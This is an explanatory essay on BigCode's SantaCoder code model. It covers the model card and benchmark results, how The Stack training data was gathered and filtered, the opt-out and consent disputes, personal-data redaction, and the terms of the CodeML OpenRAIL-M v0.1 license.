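# SantaCoder's Model Card and OpenRAIL-M License

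## The SantaCoder release and what its model card says

SantaCoder is a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that writes Python, Java and JavaScript code. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it on 22 December 2022 with a model card and a license that allows free use but forbids a list of harmful uses. BigCode released the much larger StarCoder in May 2023 and StarCoder2 in 2024. SantaCoder's documents are now of more interest than its abilities, because it was the first model for which BigCode had to put the data, limits and terms of use in writing.

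A code model is a language model trained mostly on source code. It repeatedly predicts the next token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so it can complete a function from its opening line. A model card is the document developers publish with a model to state its purpose, data, test results, limits and license. BigCode published SantaCoder on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can share models and datasets. Every model there has its own folder of files, and the card is its README.md file, which the site shows as the model's front page. The Hub also keeps each saved change to a file, so the drafts of the card are public too.

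### Why BigCode began with a small model

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries et al., 2023) traces BigCode to a conversation in Utrecht that Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research started with Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. The inspiration was BigScience, an open collaboration that had released a large multilingual language model in July 2022 and had no equivalent for code models. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li et al., 2023), the technical report on the model, notes that some groups had released their code models and others had sold access to theirs, but that these groups had not released the full training data or the methods for preparing it.

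The two companies first planned a 12-billion-parameter model to match Codex, an OpenAI model that outsiders could use only as a service. By the time they announced BigCode on 26 September 2022, they had raised the target to 15 billion. On 27 October they introduced The Stack, a dataset of source code from GitHub, and on 1 December they released version 1.1, which excluded code from the first developers to opt out. SantaCoder followed three weeks later, at the end of the first of two development cycles described by Hughes and colleagues. The second ran from January to April 2023 and produced StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters.

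Ben Allal and colleagues built SantaCoder to "de-risk" the larger model, StarCoder. They wanted to know which model design and data filtering methods worked before they used much more computing time. One of their experimental runs took 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 7,100 GPU-hours. The base version of StarCoder later took 320,256 GPU-hours, roughly 45 times as much.

### Summary and intended use

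BigCode's model card, *SantaCoder*, opens with a summary of the main model and a table of eight versions. The design uses multi-query attention, in which several parallel components of the part of the network that processes earlier text share some of their stored information. This saves memory and speeds up writing when the model handles many requests at once. BigCode also used a training method called fill-in-the-middle. It cut half of the training examples into three pieces and moved the middle piece to the end, so that the model learned to write a missing passage from the text before and after it, as it must when a programmer's cursor is halfway down a file.

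BigCode also filtered the main model's training data, removing near-duplicate files and files with either almost no comments or almost nothing but comments. The other seven versions are the experiments behind these choices. One is a baseline, two change the model's design and four change the filter. The best-known result came from the version trained only on projects with at least five GitHub stars, a sign of popularity. Ben Allal and colleagues expected popular code to be good code, but the filter lowered scores on every benchmark, by 3 to 6 percentage points on the main measure. It also removed more than 60% of the data. That might have explained the drop, but this version fell behind early in training, long before it could have run short of data. The result gave the report its subtitle, "don't reach for the stars!", and may have helped it win a Best Paper Award at the 2023 Deep Learning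 for Code workshop. The model card lists this version in its table but doesn't report how it performed.

Two statements in the summary are imprecise. BigCode describes the whole series as 1.1-billion-parameter models, but the version with ordinary attention has 1.3 billion parameters, and Ben Allal and colleagues considered the comparison with it "not entirely fair" for that reason. The summary also calls the final model "the best performing model", which is true only for writing functions from a description. The version that dropped files with unusually few characters per token was better at filling in a missing line in all three languages (67% against 62% in Java, 65% against 60% in JavaScript, 45% against 44% in Python), with half as much training.

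Under "Intended use", BigCode gives advice on prompting but doesn't list suitable or unsuitable tasks. It describes SantaCoder as "not an instruction model", meaning that the model has had no further training on requests and answers, as chat assistants have. A request such as "Write a function that computes the square root" therefore works badly. BigCode advises users to write a comment, a function header or a short description under a header, and let the model continue. This is good advice because the model learned from GitHub files, which contain text of this kind but few such requests. The uses that BigCode did not want are listed only in the license.

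### Test results

The scores come mainly from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem has a short description of a function and a set of tests, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all the tests. Both sets were originally for Python, and BigCode used MultiPL-E, which translates them into other languages.

The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Ben Allal and colleagues took the method from OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex. For each problem they had the model write n = 200 answers and counted the number c that passed. The estimate for that problem is

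pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn at random are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. If 2 answers in 200 are right, pass@1 is 1% but pass@100 is about 75%, so a high pass@100 can go with a model that is nearly always wrong. The team also turned up the randomness of the model's choices for pass@10 and pass@100, which makes the attempts more varied.

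BigCode gives these results, all from 2022:

| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| HumanEval, JavaScript | 16% | 27% | 47% |
| HumanEval, Java | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| MBPP, Python | 35% | 58% | 77% |
| MBPP, JavaScript | 28% | 51% | 70% |
| MBPP, Java | 28% | 44% | 59% |

The left-hand column matters for a user who accepts the first suggestion, and the right-hand column for one who can generate a hundred candidates and already has tests to pick out a good one.

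The model card doesn't compare SantaCoder with other models, but the technical report does, mainly with Meta's InCoder and the multilingual version of Salesforce's CodeGen. The first three score columns show HumanEval pass@100, and the last three show the share of missing lines that the model reproduced exactly.

| Model | Parameters | Java | JavaScript | Python | Java, infilling | JavaScript, infilling | Python, infilling |
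|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 6.7 billion | 36% | 38% | 47% | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| CodeGen-Multi | 2.7 billion | 42% | 39% | 39% | – | – | – |
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 41% | 47% | 49% | 62% | 60% | 44% |

SantaCoder beat a model six times its size on every measure. It also clearly beat CodeGen-Multi in JavaScript and Python but lost to it by a point in Java, so the claim in the report's abstract that SantaCoder outperforms both models is slightly too strong. The wording in the body of the report, "comparable or stronger", is more careful. Models specialised in Python still scored well above SantaCoder in that language. Ben Allal and colleagues list 57% for a 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen and 60% for a 2.5-billion-parameter Codex.

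### Training figures

BigCode says it trained the final model for 600,000 steps on 236 billion tokens, using 96 Tesla V100 GPUs for 6.2 days. Each step covered 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 600,000 steps come to 235.9 billion tokens, which matches the reported total after rounding. Ninety-six GPUs running for 6.2 days make 14,285 GPU-hours, close to the 14,284 that Hughes and colleagues give.

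The model card gives the total number of arithmetic operations as "2.1 x 10e21", which is surely a slip of notation. Programmers use 10e21 to mean 10 × 10^21, so the total, read literally, is 2.1 × 10^22. Ben Allal and colleagues put an experimental run at 1.05 × 10^21 operations and the final run at twice that, or about 2.1 × 10^21, a tenth of the card's literal figure. The hardware could not have reached the higher number. A V100 can do at most about 125 trillion operations a second at the precision BigCode used, so 96 of them running at full speed for 6.2 days would do only 6.4 × 10^21.

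The Governance Card contains a smaller error in its estimate of training emissions. It gives 124 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, including 20% for the data centre's overhead, but its stated inputs give 124 kg before the overhead and 149 kg after it. Both figures cover only the final run. The seven experimental versions, at 3.1 days each, would add about 50,000 GPU-hours.

### Limitations and omissions

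In the four-sentence limitations section, BigCode names the three programming languages, says the natural language in the files is mostly English, and warns that the generated code is "not guaranteed to work as intended" and "can be inefficient, contain bugs or exploits". An exploit here is code an attacker could use against the system that runs it.

The scores support the first warning. On the Python version of HumanEval, 82% of first attempts fail, even though the tasks are short, self-contained functions with clear descriptions. There is less evidence for the other warnings. The benchmarks check whether code gives the right output but don't measure its efficiency, and Ben Allal and colleagues report no security test. BigCode was certainly aware of the security problem. Hughes and colleagues name software security as one of the project's three main social concerns, and *Open and responsible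 development of Large Language Models for code*, a talk by one of the engineers (Li, 2023), mentions both malware and less secure suggestions. But the card's warning is general enough to apply to any code model of the period, and developers cannot learn from it how often SantaCoder writes insecure code.

The card's section on attribution also includes a warning that the model can reproduce training code word for word, but the technical report has no test of this. Removing near-duplicate files probably reduced memorization, since models tend to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, but the team measured only the effect on benchmark scores.

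The card does not mention malware in The Stack, the removal of personal data, or how well that removal worked. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a page of questions and answers about the license, discloses that the antivirus program ClamAV marked 142 files in The Stack as harmful, and it tells users to scan both the dataset and any code the model writes. It also warns that personal data may remain despite BigCode's attempt to remove it. The technical report supports this warning, since the tools found only slightly more than half of the secret keys in a test sample.

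The malware is probably the less serious omission. The Python, Java and JavaScript parts of The Stack held about 64 million files, so even if all 142 malicious files were among them, that is one file in 450,000. Missing half of the keys is a much higher rate of failure, and a user who puts SantaCoder into a product would want to know about it. The card does link to the technical report, which gives the figure. The OSAI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, lists the card as containing "the requisite information". That is fair if it means the usual headings are there and filled in.

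### How BigCode wrote the card

The card may be short partly because it was written quickly. BigCode's *Commit History* (2022) shows that the model's folder was created on 2 December and that the final checkpoint, the saved state of the finished model, was added on 20 December. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face created the card the same day. His first version, BigCode's *Create README.md*, is 168 lines long, but nearly all of it is a header for the website's software, with 0.0 in place of every score, and the only text for human readers is the title.

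He revised the file once more that day and six times on 21 December. A late edit before the release, BigCode's *Update README.md*, added a fuller summary and a note that SantaCoder is not an instruction model. The card still had an empty link for the paper and "TODO" under the citation heading. Its text was about two days old when the first users read it.

Contributors kept editing the card afterwards. They linked the paper and fixed the example code, and de Vries made four edits. For more than three months the card omitted the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, which anyone fitting SantaCoder into a code editor needs to know. A user called muhtasham added it some time after 3 April 2023, first as "2k tokens" in BigCode's *Added missing info about context window* and then as 2,048 in BigCode's *Updated Context length precision*. This user was probably involved in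 BigCode, since *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) lists a Muhtasham Oblokulov among its co-authors.

The last addition to the model card was a single line telling users how to spell the special markers that show where the missing passage goes. SantaCoder's markers have a hyphen where StarCoder's have an underscore. Loubna Ben Allal added the line after a user on Hugging Face suggested it, pointing out that people hardly notice the difference and that the resulting error does not appear every time.

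## Where the training data came from and who could opt out

BigCode trained SantaCoder on part of version 1.1 of The Stack. The model card says that BigCode had "excluded opt-out requests" from this data, a phrase BigCode added in a late edit before the release. The statement is true, but the requests came from nine developers, and anyone else who wanted to opt out had about four days to do so.

### From GitHub to the base dataset

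To collect the code, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (*The Stack*, 2022) started with GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity, and extracted the names of 220.9 million repositories (project folders) from 2015 to early 2022. Between November 2021 and June 2022 they downloaded 137.4 million of them. Owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. The downloads contained 51.8 billion files, but only about a tenth were unique.

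The team then looked for permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any reuse, often on condition that users keep the notices. GHArchive listed a license for 26.4 million repositories. For the rest, the team ran a program that searches for license texts and guesses which license each one is. The program found no license for more than 80% of repositories, and BigCode left them out.

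A repository qualified for The Stack only if every license found in it was permissive. A file was included if at least one qualifying repository contained it, so a file wrongly copied into an MIT project could enter the dataset as permissive code even if its original license was the GPL, which requires derived software to keep the same license. The first version of The Stack also included three licenses with weaker versions of the GPL's conditions, which the team had mistaken for permissive ones. For version 1.1, they dropped these and adopted the Blue Oak Council's list of 193 permissive licenses.

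For SantaCoder's three languages, the volume of code shrank as follows:

| Stage | Python | Java | JavaScript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code collected | 738 GB | 1,312 GB | 5,820 GB | 7,870 GB |
| Permissive licenses only (The Stack v1.1) | 201 GB | 266 GB | 496 GB | 964 GB |
| After removing near-duplicates | 80 GB | 113 GB | 166 GB | 359 GB |
| Base dataset for SantaCoder | 76 GB | 110 GB | 83 GB | 268 GB |

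The team treated two files as near-duplicates if their sets of words had a Jaccard similarity above 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the files share divided by the number that occur in either.

The last row also reflects the redaction of personal data, the removal of files containing benchmark problems (which would have let the model learn the answers) and the removal of files with very long lines or few letters and digits. JavaScript lost half its volume at this stage but only about 7% of its files. Most of the lost volume was probably minified code, which developers compress onto a few very long lines so that web pages load faster.

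### The final filters and the stars result

Ben Allal and colleagues tested four more filters on the 268 GB of data, training one model for each. The table shows changes in pass@100 in percentage points, and its last column shows how well each model filled in missing lines.

| Filter | Data left | HumanEval | MBPP | Infilling (Java / JavaScript / Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 268 GB | – | – | 64% / 61% / 42% |
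| At least five stars | 83 GB | 3–6 lower | 3–6 lower | 54% / 57% / 37% |
| Share of comments | 216 GB | 0–2 higher | mixed | 62% / 59% / 44% |
| Stricter near-duplicate removal | 216 GB | 1–3 higher | 1–4 higher | 66% / 57% / 45% |
| Characters per token | 254 GB | little change | little change | 67% / 65% / 45% |

The final model used the comment filter and the stricter removal of near-duplicates. The comment filter kept files in which comments made up between 1% and 80% of the text. The stricter near-duplicate removal compared runs of five words instead of single words and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7, which removed another 16–20% of files. The gains are small for single training runs, and one percentage point on HumanEval is fewer than two of its 164 problems.

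The stars result is much firmer, because the losses appear in every language and on every test. Earlier projects, including PolyCoder, had used stars as a sign of quality. Stars may have failed as a filter because people give them to projects for being useful, which is weak evidence of how instructive each file is. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars, so BigCode had good reason to want code from little-noticed projects, whose owners were also among the people least likely to hear about an opt-out.

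### Who could opt out in time

BigCode received opt-out requests from nine developers before its cut-off date of 31 October 2022. They had 299 repositories between them. BigCode had already left 161 of these out of The Stack because they lacked a permissive license, and it removed the other 138 from version 1.1. It had downloaded about 17 million repositories under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses alone, so the opt-outs removed roughly one in 120,000.

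BigCode had announced the dataset on 27 October, four days before the cut-off. In the version of their paper released that day, Kocetkov and colleagues told developers who wanted their code removed to follow the instructions on BigCode's website. They listed the steps in the November version, which were probably the same in October. A developer filled in a form with a GitHub username and email address, waited for an invitation to a private repository, and opened a request there to prove that the username was theirs. Someone at BigCode checked the request by hand. Developers who opted out had to withdraw all of their public repositories.

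Developers can check whether The Stack includes their code by looking up their GitHub username on a web page called "Am I in The Stack", which opened on 15 November, according to BigCode's *Milestones*. Before that, a developer who had heard of the dataset would have had to search through three terabytes of code or opt out without knowing whether their code was in it.

The cut-off date is somewhat uncertain. BigCode's *Datasets* and *Dataset Card for The Stack* both give 15 November for version 1.1, but the October date is more likely to be right, since the technical report gives it together with exact counts. Even a 15 November cut-off would have helped very few people, because the lookup tool opened that day.

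BigCode publicized the tool again on 12 December, ten days before SantaCoder's release. By then version 1.1 was out, and requests made after the cut-off had to wait for version 1.2 in March 2023. A developer who opted out in late November and read the model card at Christmas could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that SantaCoder had not learned from their code. A date in the card would have prevented this. The card's claim is good evidence that BigCode acted on the requests it had, but very weak evidence that the developers who remained in the dataset had agreed to be there.

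### Personal data

Before training, BigCode tried to remove email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) and secret keys (which give programs access to online services). It found the addresses with search patterns and the keys with a tool called detect-secrets, and added checks to avoid deleting harmless strings. It replaced each email address with a random one at example.com and each IP address with one of five invented ones.

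To test the tools, Ben Allal and colleagues started with 4,000 files in 11 languages and picked 400 likely to contain personal data. Twelve BigCode members marked up the 400 files, which contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and 34 keys. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that the tools find. Both were above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80%, but recall was just over 50%.

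With 34 keys in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be between about 35% and 70%. It may well be towards the lower end, because the team chose the 400 files using similar tools, so keys that such tools can't recognize were less likely to be in the test.

The team then ran the tools on the training data:

| Language | Files scanned | Files with detections | Files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
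| Python | 15.1 million | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Java | 25.1 million | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| JavaScript | 23.7 million | 3.5% | 3.1% |

Some files needed no change because they contained only addresses that BigCode did not consider sensitive, such as those used inside private networks. The figure for JavaScript may be low because the team had already filtered out files with very long lines.

BigCode did not redact names, usernames or passwords. Its members had marked these in the test files, but the team left detecting them for later work. StarCoder's redaction tool eventually covered names and passwords. The redaction applied only to the training copy, so anyone who downloaded The Stack still got the original addresses and keys.

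### Attribution

The model card's attribution section covers what users owe the people who wrote the training code. In the first version, BigCode said that it had kept only permissively licensed code but that the model could still produce code "verbatim from the dataset which requires attribution". Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face proposed a new wording in *Update model card Attribution Section* (CarlosMF, 2022) on 22 December, the day of the release, and Leandro von Werra accepted it the same day.

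The text that von Werra and Muñoz Ferrandis published says the code's license "might require attribution and/or other specific requirements" that users must respect. This wording is accurate because some permissive licenses require no credit, while others require more than credit. Apache 2.0, for example, requires people who distribute modified files to state that they changed them.

In both versions, BigCode points users to a search index of the training data, where they can paste in generated code and look for its source. This is useful, and few developers of code models offered anything like it in 2022. But users will only search if they already suspect that code was copied, and a text search can easily miss code in which the model has changed the variable names. Even a match may lead to the wrong person, because when several repositories contain the same file, the dataset records those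 with the most stars, forks (copies made on GitHub) and open issues, and the original author's repository may not be among them.

Hughes and colleagues wrongly write in the Governance Card that BigCode "chose to only keep licenses without an attribution clause". The reason they give is that nobody could guarantee that a model's users would give credit. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, repeats the error in its case study of BigCode. The 193 licenses that Kocetkov and colleagues list for version 1.1 include MIT and Apache 2.0, which both require copies to keep the copyright notice. They also include several versions of CC-BY, which requires attribution, and BSD-3-Clause-Attribution.

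BigCode could hardly have built the dataset using only licenses that require no credit, which is the rule the Governance Card describes. Of the permissive licenses among the 20 most common on GitHub, only the Unlicense and CC0 meet that rule. They cover about 0.7 million repositories, compared with 13.2 million for MIT alone. The Governance Card also says elsewhere that users of The Stack must comply with attribution clauses. For attribution requirements, developers should rely on SantaCoder's model card.

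### The dispute over consent

According to Hughes and colleagues, BigCode took an open-source license as a sign that developers were willing to have their code used for training, because people who choose such a license usually want others to reuse their work. But many had chosen theirs before code models existed, so BigCode also let them opt out.

A user called ghisvail rejected the opt-out approach in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on The Stack's dataset page, writing that it "Should have been opt-in in the first place". Someone replying on behalf of Hugging Face called the dataset a practical middle ground, big enough to train good models and more open than the usual practice of collecting the same repositories in secret. Ghisvail called this a false dichotomy because BigCode could have asked for permission.

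Ghisvail is right that silence doesn't count as consent just because other companies are secretive. But the objection leaves out that most owners of 137 million repositories would never have answered a request for permission, and the resulting dataset might have been too small to train a competitive model.

A later commenter in the same discussion accepted that Apache 2.0 gives permission under copyright, but objected that it was written some twenty years ago. In research on people, informed consent means that participants know the likely consequences of taking part, and nobody choosing a license in 2010 could have had code models in mind. The first nine requests fit this argument. About 46% of those developers' repositories were in The Stack, whereas only about 14% of all the repositories BigCode downloaded had a common permissive license. So some people who license their code permissively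 still object to training, although with only nine developers, a single prolific one could account for the difference.

BigCode also sought developers' views through interviews and workshops with 50 participants, mostly from North America and Europe, between January and March 2023. Most were neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, all liked the lookup tool, and no one interviewed wanted to opt out. But BigCode found these people through the Alan Turing Institute, Open Data Day and the Mozilla Festival, where supporters of open data are common. The results show that people like being told how their code is used and having a choice, but not how many of GitHub's users would have agreed if asked.

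Some of those who opted out told BigCode that they wanted an opt-in system or thought it unfair to use their code without paying them. Some feared legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to their work. Others said that their code contained personal data or was too poor in quality to learn from.

Even a successful opt-out request has limited effect because permissive licenses allow anyone to copy a project, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such copies are hard to find and remove. BigCode's rule makes this worse by accepting any file that appears in at least one permissively licensed repository. Some code from the 138 removed repositories may therefore have reached SantaCoder through other people's copies.

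BigCode also cannot remove code from a finished model. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from them an open technical problem. People who download The Stack must agree to switch to newer versions as BigCode removes code, but this doesn't change models they have already trained.

### Requests since SantaCoder

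Forty-four people had opted out by the 9 February 2023 cut-off for StarCoder's training data. By then, BigCode had made opting out much easier by adding a link in the lookup tool to a ready-made GitHub request, which took two clicks to send. BigCode could check automatically that the sender owned the repositories, and developers could withdraw selected repositories instead of all of them.

The number of requests has grown a great deal since then. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* counts 1,664 issues in BigCode's opt-out repository, and a commenter in *Opt-out form* put the number at over 1,700. One person can file several requests, so the comparison with 44 people is only rough. The same commenter thought BigCode had not dealt with even the earliest requests. Neither count separates completed requests from pending ones, so the size of the backlog in 2026 is unclear.

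People who asked to opt out certainly faced long waits, though. BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months, but it released version 1.2 in March 2023 and the next version in 2024. In *Legal issue(s)*, arborelia complained that the new version left out opt-out requests from the past year, and that these were most of the requests ever made.

In 2026 Hugging Face released version 3, a new collection of code from 224 million repositories as they stood in August 2025. The opt-out process is much the same, and developers use the same lookup tool. Hugging Face applied existing opt-out requests before the release and promises to apply new ones before each update.

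The bigger change is in which code is included by default. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the dataset contains permissively licensed files and files with no detected license, a practice that began with version 2. BigCode had excluded unlicensed repositories from SantaCoder's training data. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that unlicensed files give the public no right to reuse them. BigCode's original argument, that an open-source license shows willingness, cannot justify including these files, and the developers who wrote them can only opt out. Hugging Face also publishes the full collection without removing personal data, though it redacts this data from the smaller version meant for training.

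Version 3 has revived the old dispute, for example among developers of NixOS, a Linux-based operating system. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor objected to the inclusion of the project's code but could not withdraw it, because only a repository's owner can do so and the NixOS organization is the owner. Others replied that the MIT license already permits this use and that people with strong views should choose a different license at the start. One thought removal was pointless because companies had surely trained on the code already. Another wanted the code kept in so that models would get better at writing for NixOS, but offered to put the request on the agenda of the project's steering committee.

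## The license of December 2022

BigCode released SantaCoder under CodeML OpenRAIL-M v0.1. Both the model and the license are dated 22 December 2022. The license was an interim text, because BigCode was still drafting the one for its main release, then planned for March 2023. The model card now names the later v1 license, though a second card for the same model still names v0.1. The original license is otherwise easy to miss, because Ben Allal and colleagues mention only "an OpenRAIL license" in their abstract, and BigCode labeled the model only "openrail" the day before its release.

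### Where the text came from

The idea of using licenses to restrict how AI is used predates BigCode. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor and colleagues proposed licenses as a "legally enforceable" way for developers to control how others use their AI systems. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, by the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, sets two conditions for calling a license a RAIL. The license must forbid certain uses, and it must require everyone who passes the model on to forbid at least the same ones.

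The first ancestor of SantaCoder's license is the one BigScience (2022) wrote for its language model, BLOOM, dated 19 May 2022. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, people kept asking whether BLOOM was open, and some other models had similar licenses that allowed only research. The Initiative therefore introduced the name OpenRAIL for licenses that forbid certain uses and leave everything else free. BigScience adapted BLOOM's license into one for any model, BigScience OpenRAIL-M, dated 18 August 2022.

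BigCode started from this August text and lists four changes. It rewrote the preamble for code models, moved the accompanying source code to the Apache 2.0 license, removed the requirement to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, and added a ban on generating or spreading malware.

BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022) also differs from the August text in ways that BigCode did not list. BigCode narrowed BigScience's requirement to disclose machine-generated content from "any context" to "any public context". It changed the definition of the licensor from "copyright owner" to "rights owner", and added that the conditions on use still apply if the copyright and patent grants turn out to be unenforceable. The last two changes suggest that the drafters already doubted whether copyright covers a model's weights.

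### What the license allows and requires

Clause 2 gives everyone a free, worldwide and permanent copyright license to copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model. Clause 3 does the same for any patents the contributors hold on their work, but users who bring a patent suit over the model lose the patent license. Commercial use is allowed.

The license's conditions reach further than those of an ordinary open-source license, partly because of how it defines a derivative. A derivative of SantaCoder can be a fine-tuned copy (one trained further on someone's own data) or a separate model trained on SantaCoder's output to perform similarly. A developer who has SantaCoder write 100,000 functions and trains a new model to imitate them has made a derivative, even if the new model shares none of SantaCoder's weights. A model whose training data happens to include some code that SantaCoder wrote,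 collected from GitHub, is probably not a derivative, because the definition requires that the developer aim for similar performance.

The license also defines distribution to include offering the model as an online service. Under most open-source licenses, a company that runs software on its own servers has not distributed it.

Under clause 4, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must write the use restrictions into their own terms as "an enforceable provision" and tell users about them. They must also give recipients a copy of the license, mark the files they changed and keep existing notices. Otherwise they can choose their own terms. Under clause 5, they must also require their users to comply with the restrictions.

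BigCode claims no rights in the code SantaCoder generates. Clause 6 makes users accountable for that code and forbids using it in any way that violates the license. BigCode gives no warranty and excludes nearly all liability, so a company that ships generated code with a security hole bears the cost itself.

In clause 7, BigCode reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the license, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model or modify its output. BigCode explains that the model has no built-in mechanism for remote restriction, so the right matters only when someone hosts the model and can revoke a user's access key, not when a user runs a copy on their own computer.

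### The use restrictions

Attachment A contains 14 use restrictions, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Crime and attacks on computers | Breaking any applicable law; generating or spreading malware |
| Deception | Spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others; impersonating people without their consent; publishing machine-generated content without disclosing its origin |
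| Harm to people | Exploiting or harming minors; spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone; defaming or harassing others; exploiting a group's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause harm |
| Discrimination and automated decisions | Discriminating by legally protected characteristics; discriminating against or harming people because of their social behavior or personality; fully automated decisions that damage legal rights or create binding obligations |
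| Medicine and justice | Giving medical advice and interpreting medical results; producing information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum |

The license prohibits false information only if it is meant to harm others, but it prohibits discrimination even if nobody intended it. The medical restriction applies regardless of intent or harm.

Of the license's 14 use restrictions, only the malware ban is new. The other 13 come from BigScience's August text, which closely follows BLOOM's license. An account of BLOOM's release on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website traces that license's restrictions to several sources, including the prohibited uses in BLOOM's model card and the draft of the EU's AI Act. This origin explains why the license for a code completion model has rules about asylum procedures. It also explains why the license forbids deliberate malware but has no rule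 about putting insecure generated code into use without checking it, which is a much more likely way for a code model to cause harm. BigCode acknowledges that the list does not cover every harmful use.

### A coding assistant built on SantaCoder

BigCode gives the example of a company that fine-tunes one of its models and sells it as a coding assistant. For instance, a company could train SantaCoder further on its own code and charge programmers a monthly fee to use the result through an online service.

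The license allows all of this, and the company can keep its fine-tuned weights and training data secret. But BigCode counts the assistant as a derivative, and hosting it counts as distribution even though customers never receive the weights. The company's terms of service must therefore include the use restrictions in enforceable form. The company must also tell customers about the restrictions and require them to comply, and BigCode expects it to make clear that a model writes the suggestions. It is less clear whether customers of a hosted service are "recipients of the Model", who must get a copy of the license, but a link to the text would easily settle the matter.

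The customers may not use the assistant to write ransomware or to build a system that rejects loan applications with no human involved. If a customer trains a rival model on the assistant's suggestions to make it perform similarly, the restrictions also apply to that model.

It is uncertain what the company must do about a customer who breaks the rules. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) examined the same wording in BigScience's license. He pointed out that a duty to include an enforceable provision is not a duty to enforce it, and that requiring users "to comply" could mean anything from warning them to suing them. If a customer used the assistant to attack a hospital, the company could presumably sue for breach of its terms. But the license does not make clear whether BigCode or the hospital could sue the customer, or whether BigCode could sue the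 company for doing nothing. It also does not name a particular organization as licensor.

### Three hard cases

A security team might want SantaCoder to write malware samples for testing its defenses. BigCode reads the word "malware" as including an intent to harm, and gives the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on malicious code so that it can produce more. On that reading, the team is probably within the license, since it wants to prevent harm. But intent could also refer to what the program is built to do, and working ransomware is built to do damage no matter who runs it. BigCode's explanation is not part of the license, and the license has no exception for research. For the August license, the RAIL Initiative advises people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for permission. A cautious team would also ask for permission here, or generate harmless test files.

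The disclosure rule affects far more people. The restriction lists code as an example of content, so on a literal reading, a programmer who publishes a function from SantaCoder on GitHub without saying that a machine wrote it has broken the license. The rule sets no minimum length. BigCode explains that the company behind an assistant must inform its users, but not what those users must do when they publish the code. A note in the project's README would probably be enough, and code in a private repository needs none. Still, many users must have broken the rule without knowing it, and nobody could reliably have caught them.

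Limiting the rule to public contexts also only partly meets an objection to BLOOM's license. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, the researcher murawaki explained that BLOOM's rule threatened work on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which can help people evade censorship but fails if the text must carry a label. BigCode's wording would allow such an unlabeled message in a private email but not in a public post.

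The license's restriction on medical advice is unclear for some software written with SantaCoder. A programmer can clearly use the model to write a clinic's booking page. If the programmer uses it to write a symptom checker, the finished program gives medical advice but the model doesn't. The restriction covers uses of the model, which favors the programmer, but clause 6 also forbids uses of the output that break the license, and here the output is the program. It makes more sense to read the restriction as covering only advice from the model itself, since BigScience wrote it for models whose text a patient might mistake for a doctor's opinion. But a hospital's lawyers could reasonably refuse to rely on that reading, particularly as the license has no exception for software that doctors supervise.

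### How the license and the model card fit together

BigCode states in the preamble that the model card "informed" the license. That claim had substance for BLOOM, because the card listed prohibited uses and the license gave them legal form. SantaCoder's card has no such list, and 13 of the 14 restrictions are older than the card. BigCode seems to have carried over BigScience's sentence without the same link between card and license.

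Users still need both documents, but v0.1 requires distributors to pass on only the license. The license does not even cover documentation, which it classes as "Complementary Material". The company with the coding assistant could therefore pass on the ban on writing malware and meet every other condition without showing its customers the card's warning about insecure code. Those customers would not be told that the assistant might leave their own software open to malware.

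### Is it open source?

BigCode states that v0.1 is not an open-source license under the standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains. Open-source software must be free to use for any purpose, and v0.1 prohibits 14 kinds of use. BigCode defends the license on the grounds that it puts no other limits on reuse, sale or adaptation, and that a model's creators should do what they can to prevent harm. That may justify the restrictions, but it doesn't make the license open source, and the "Open" in its name makes it easy to assume otherwise.

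The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licenses qualify. Paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use beyond those that ensure attribution and sharing on comparable terms, but paragraph 84 accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" against significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if those terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

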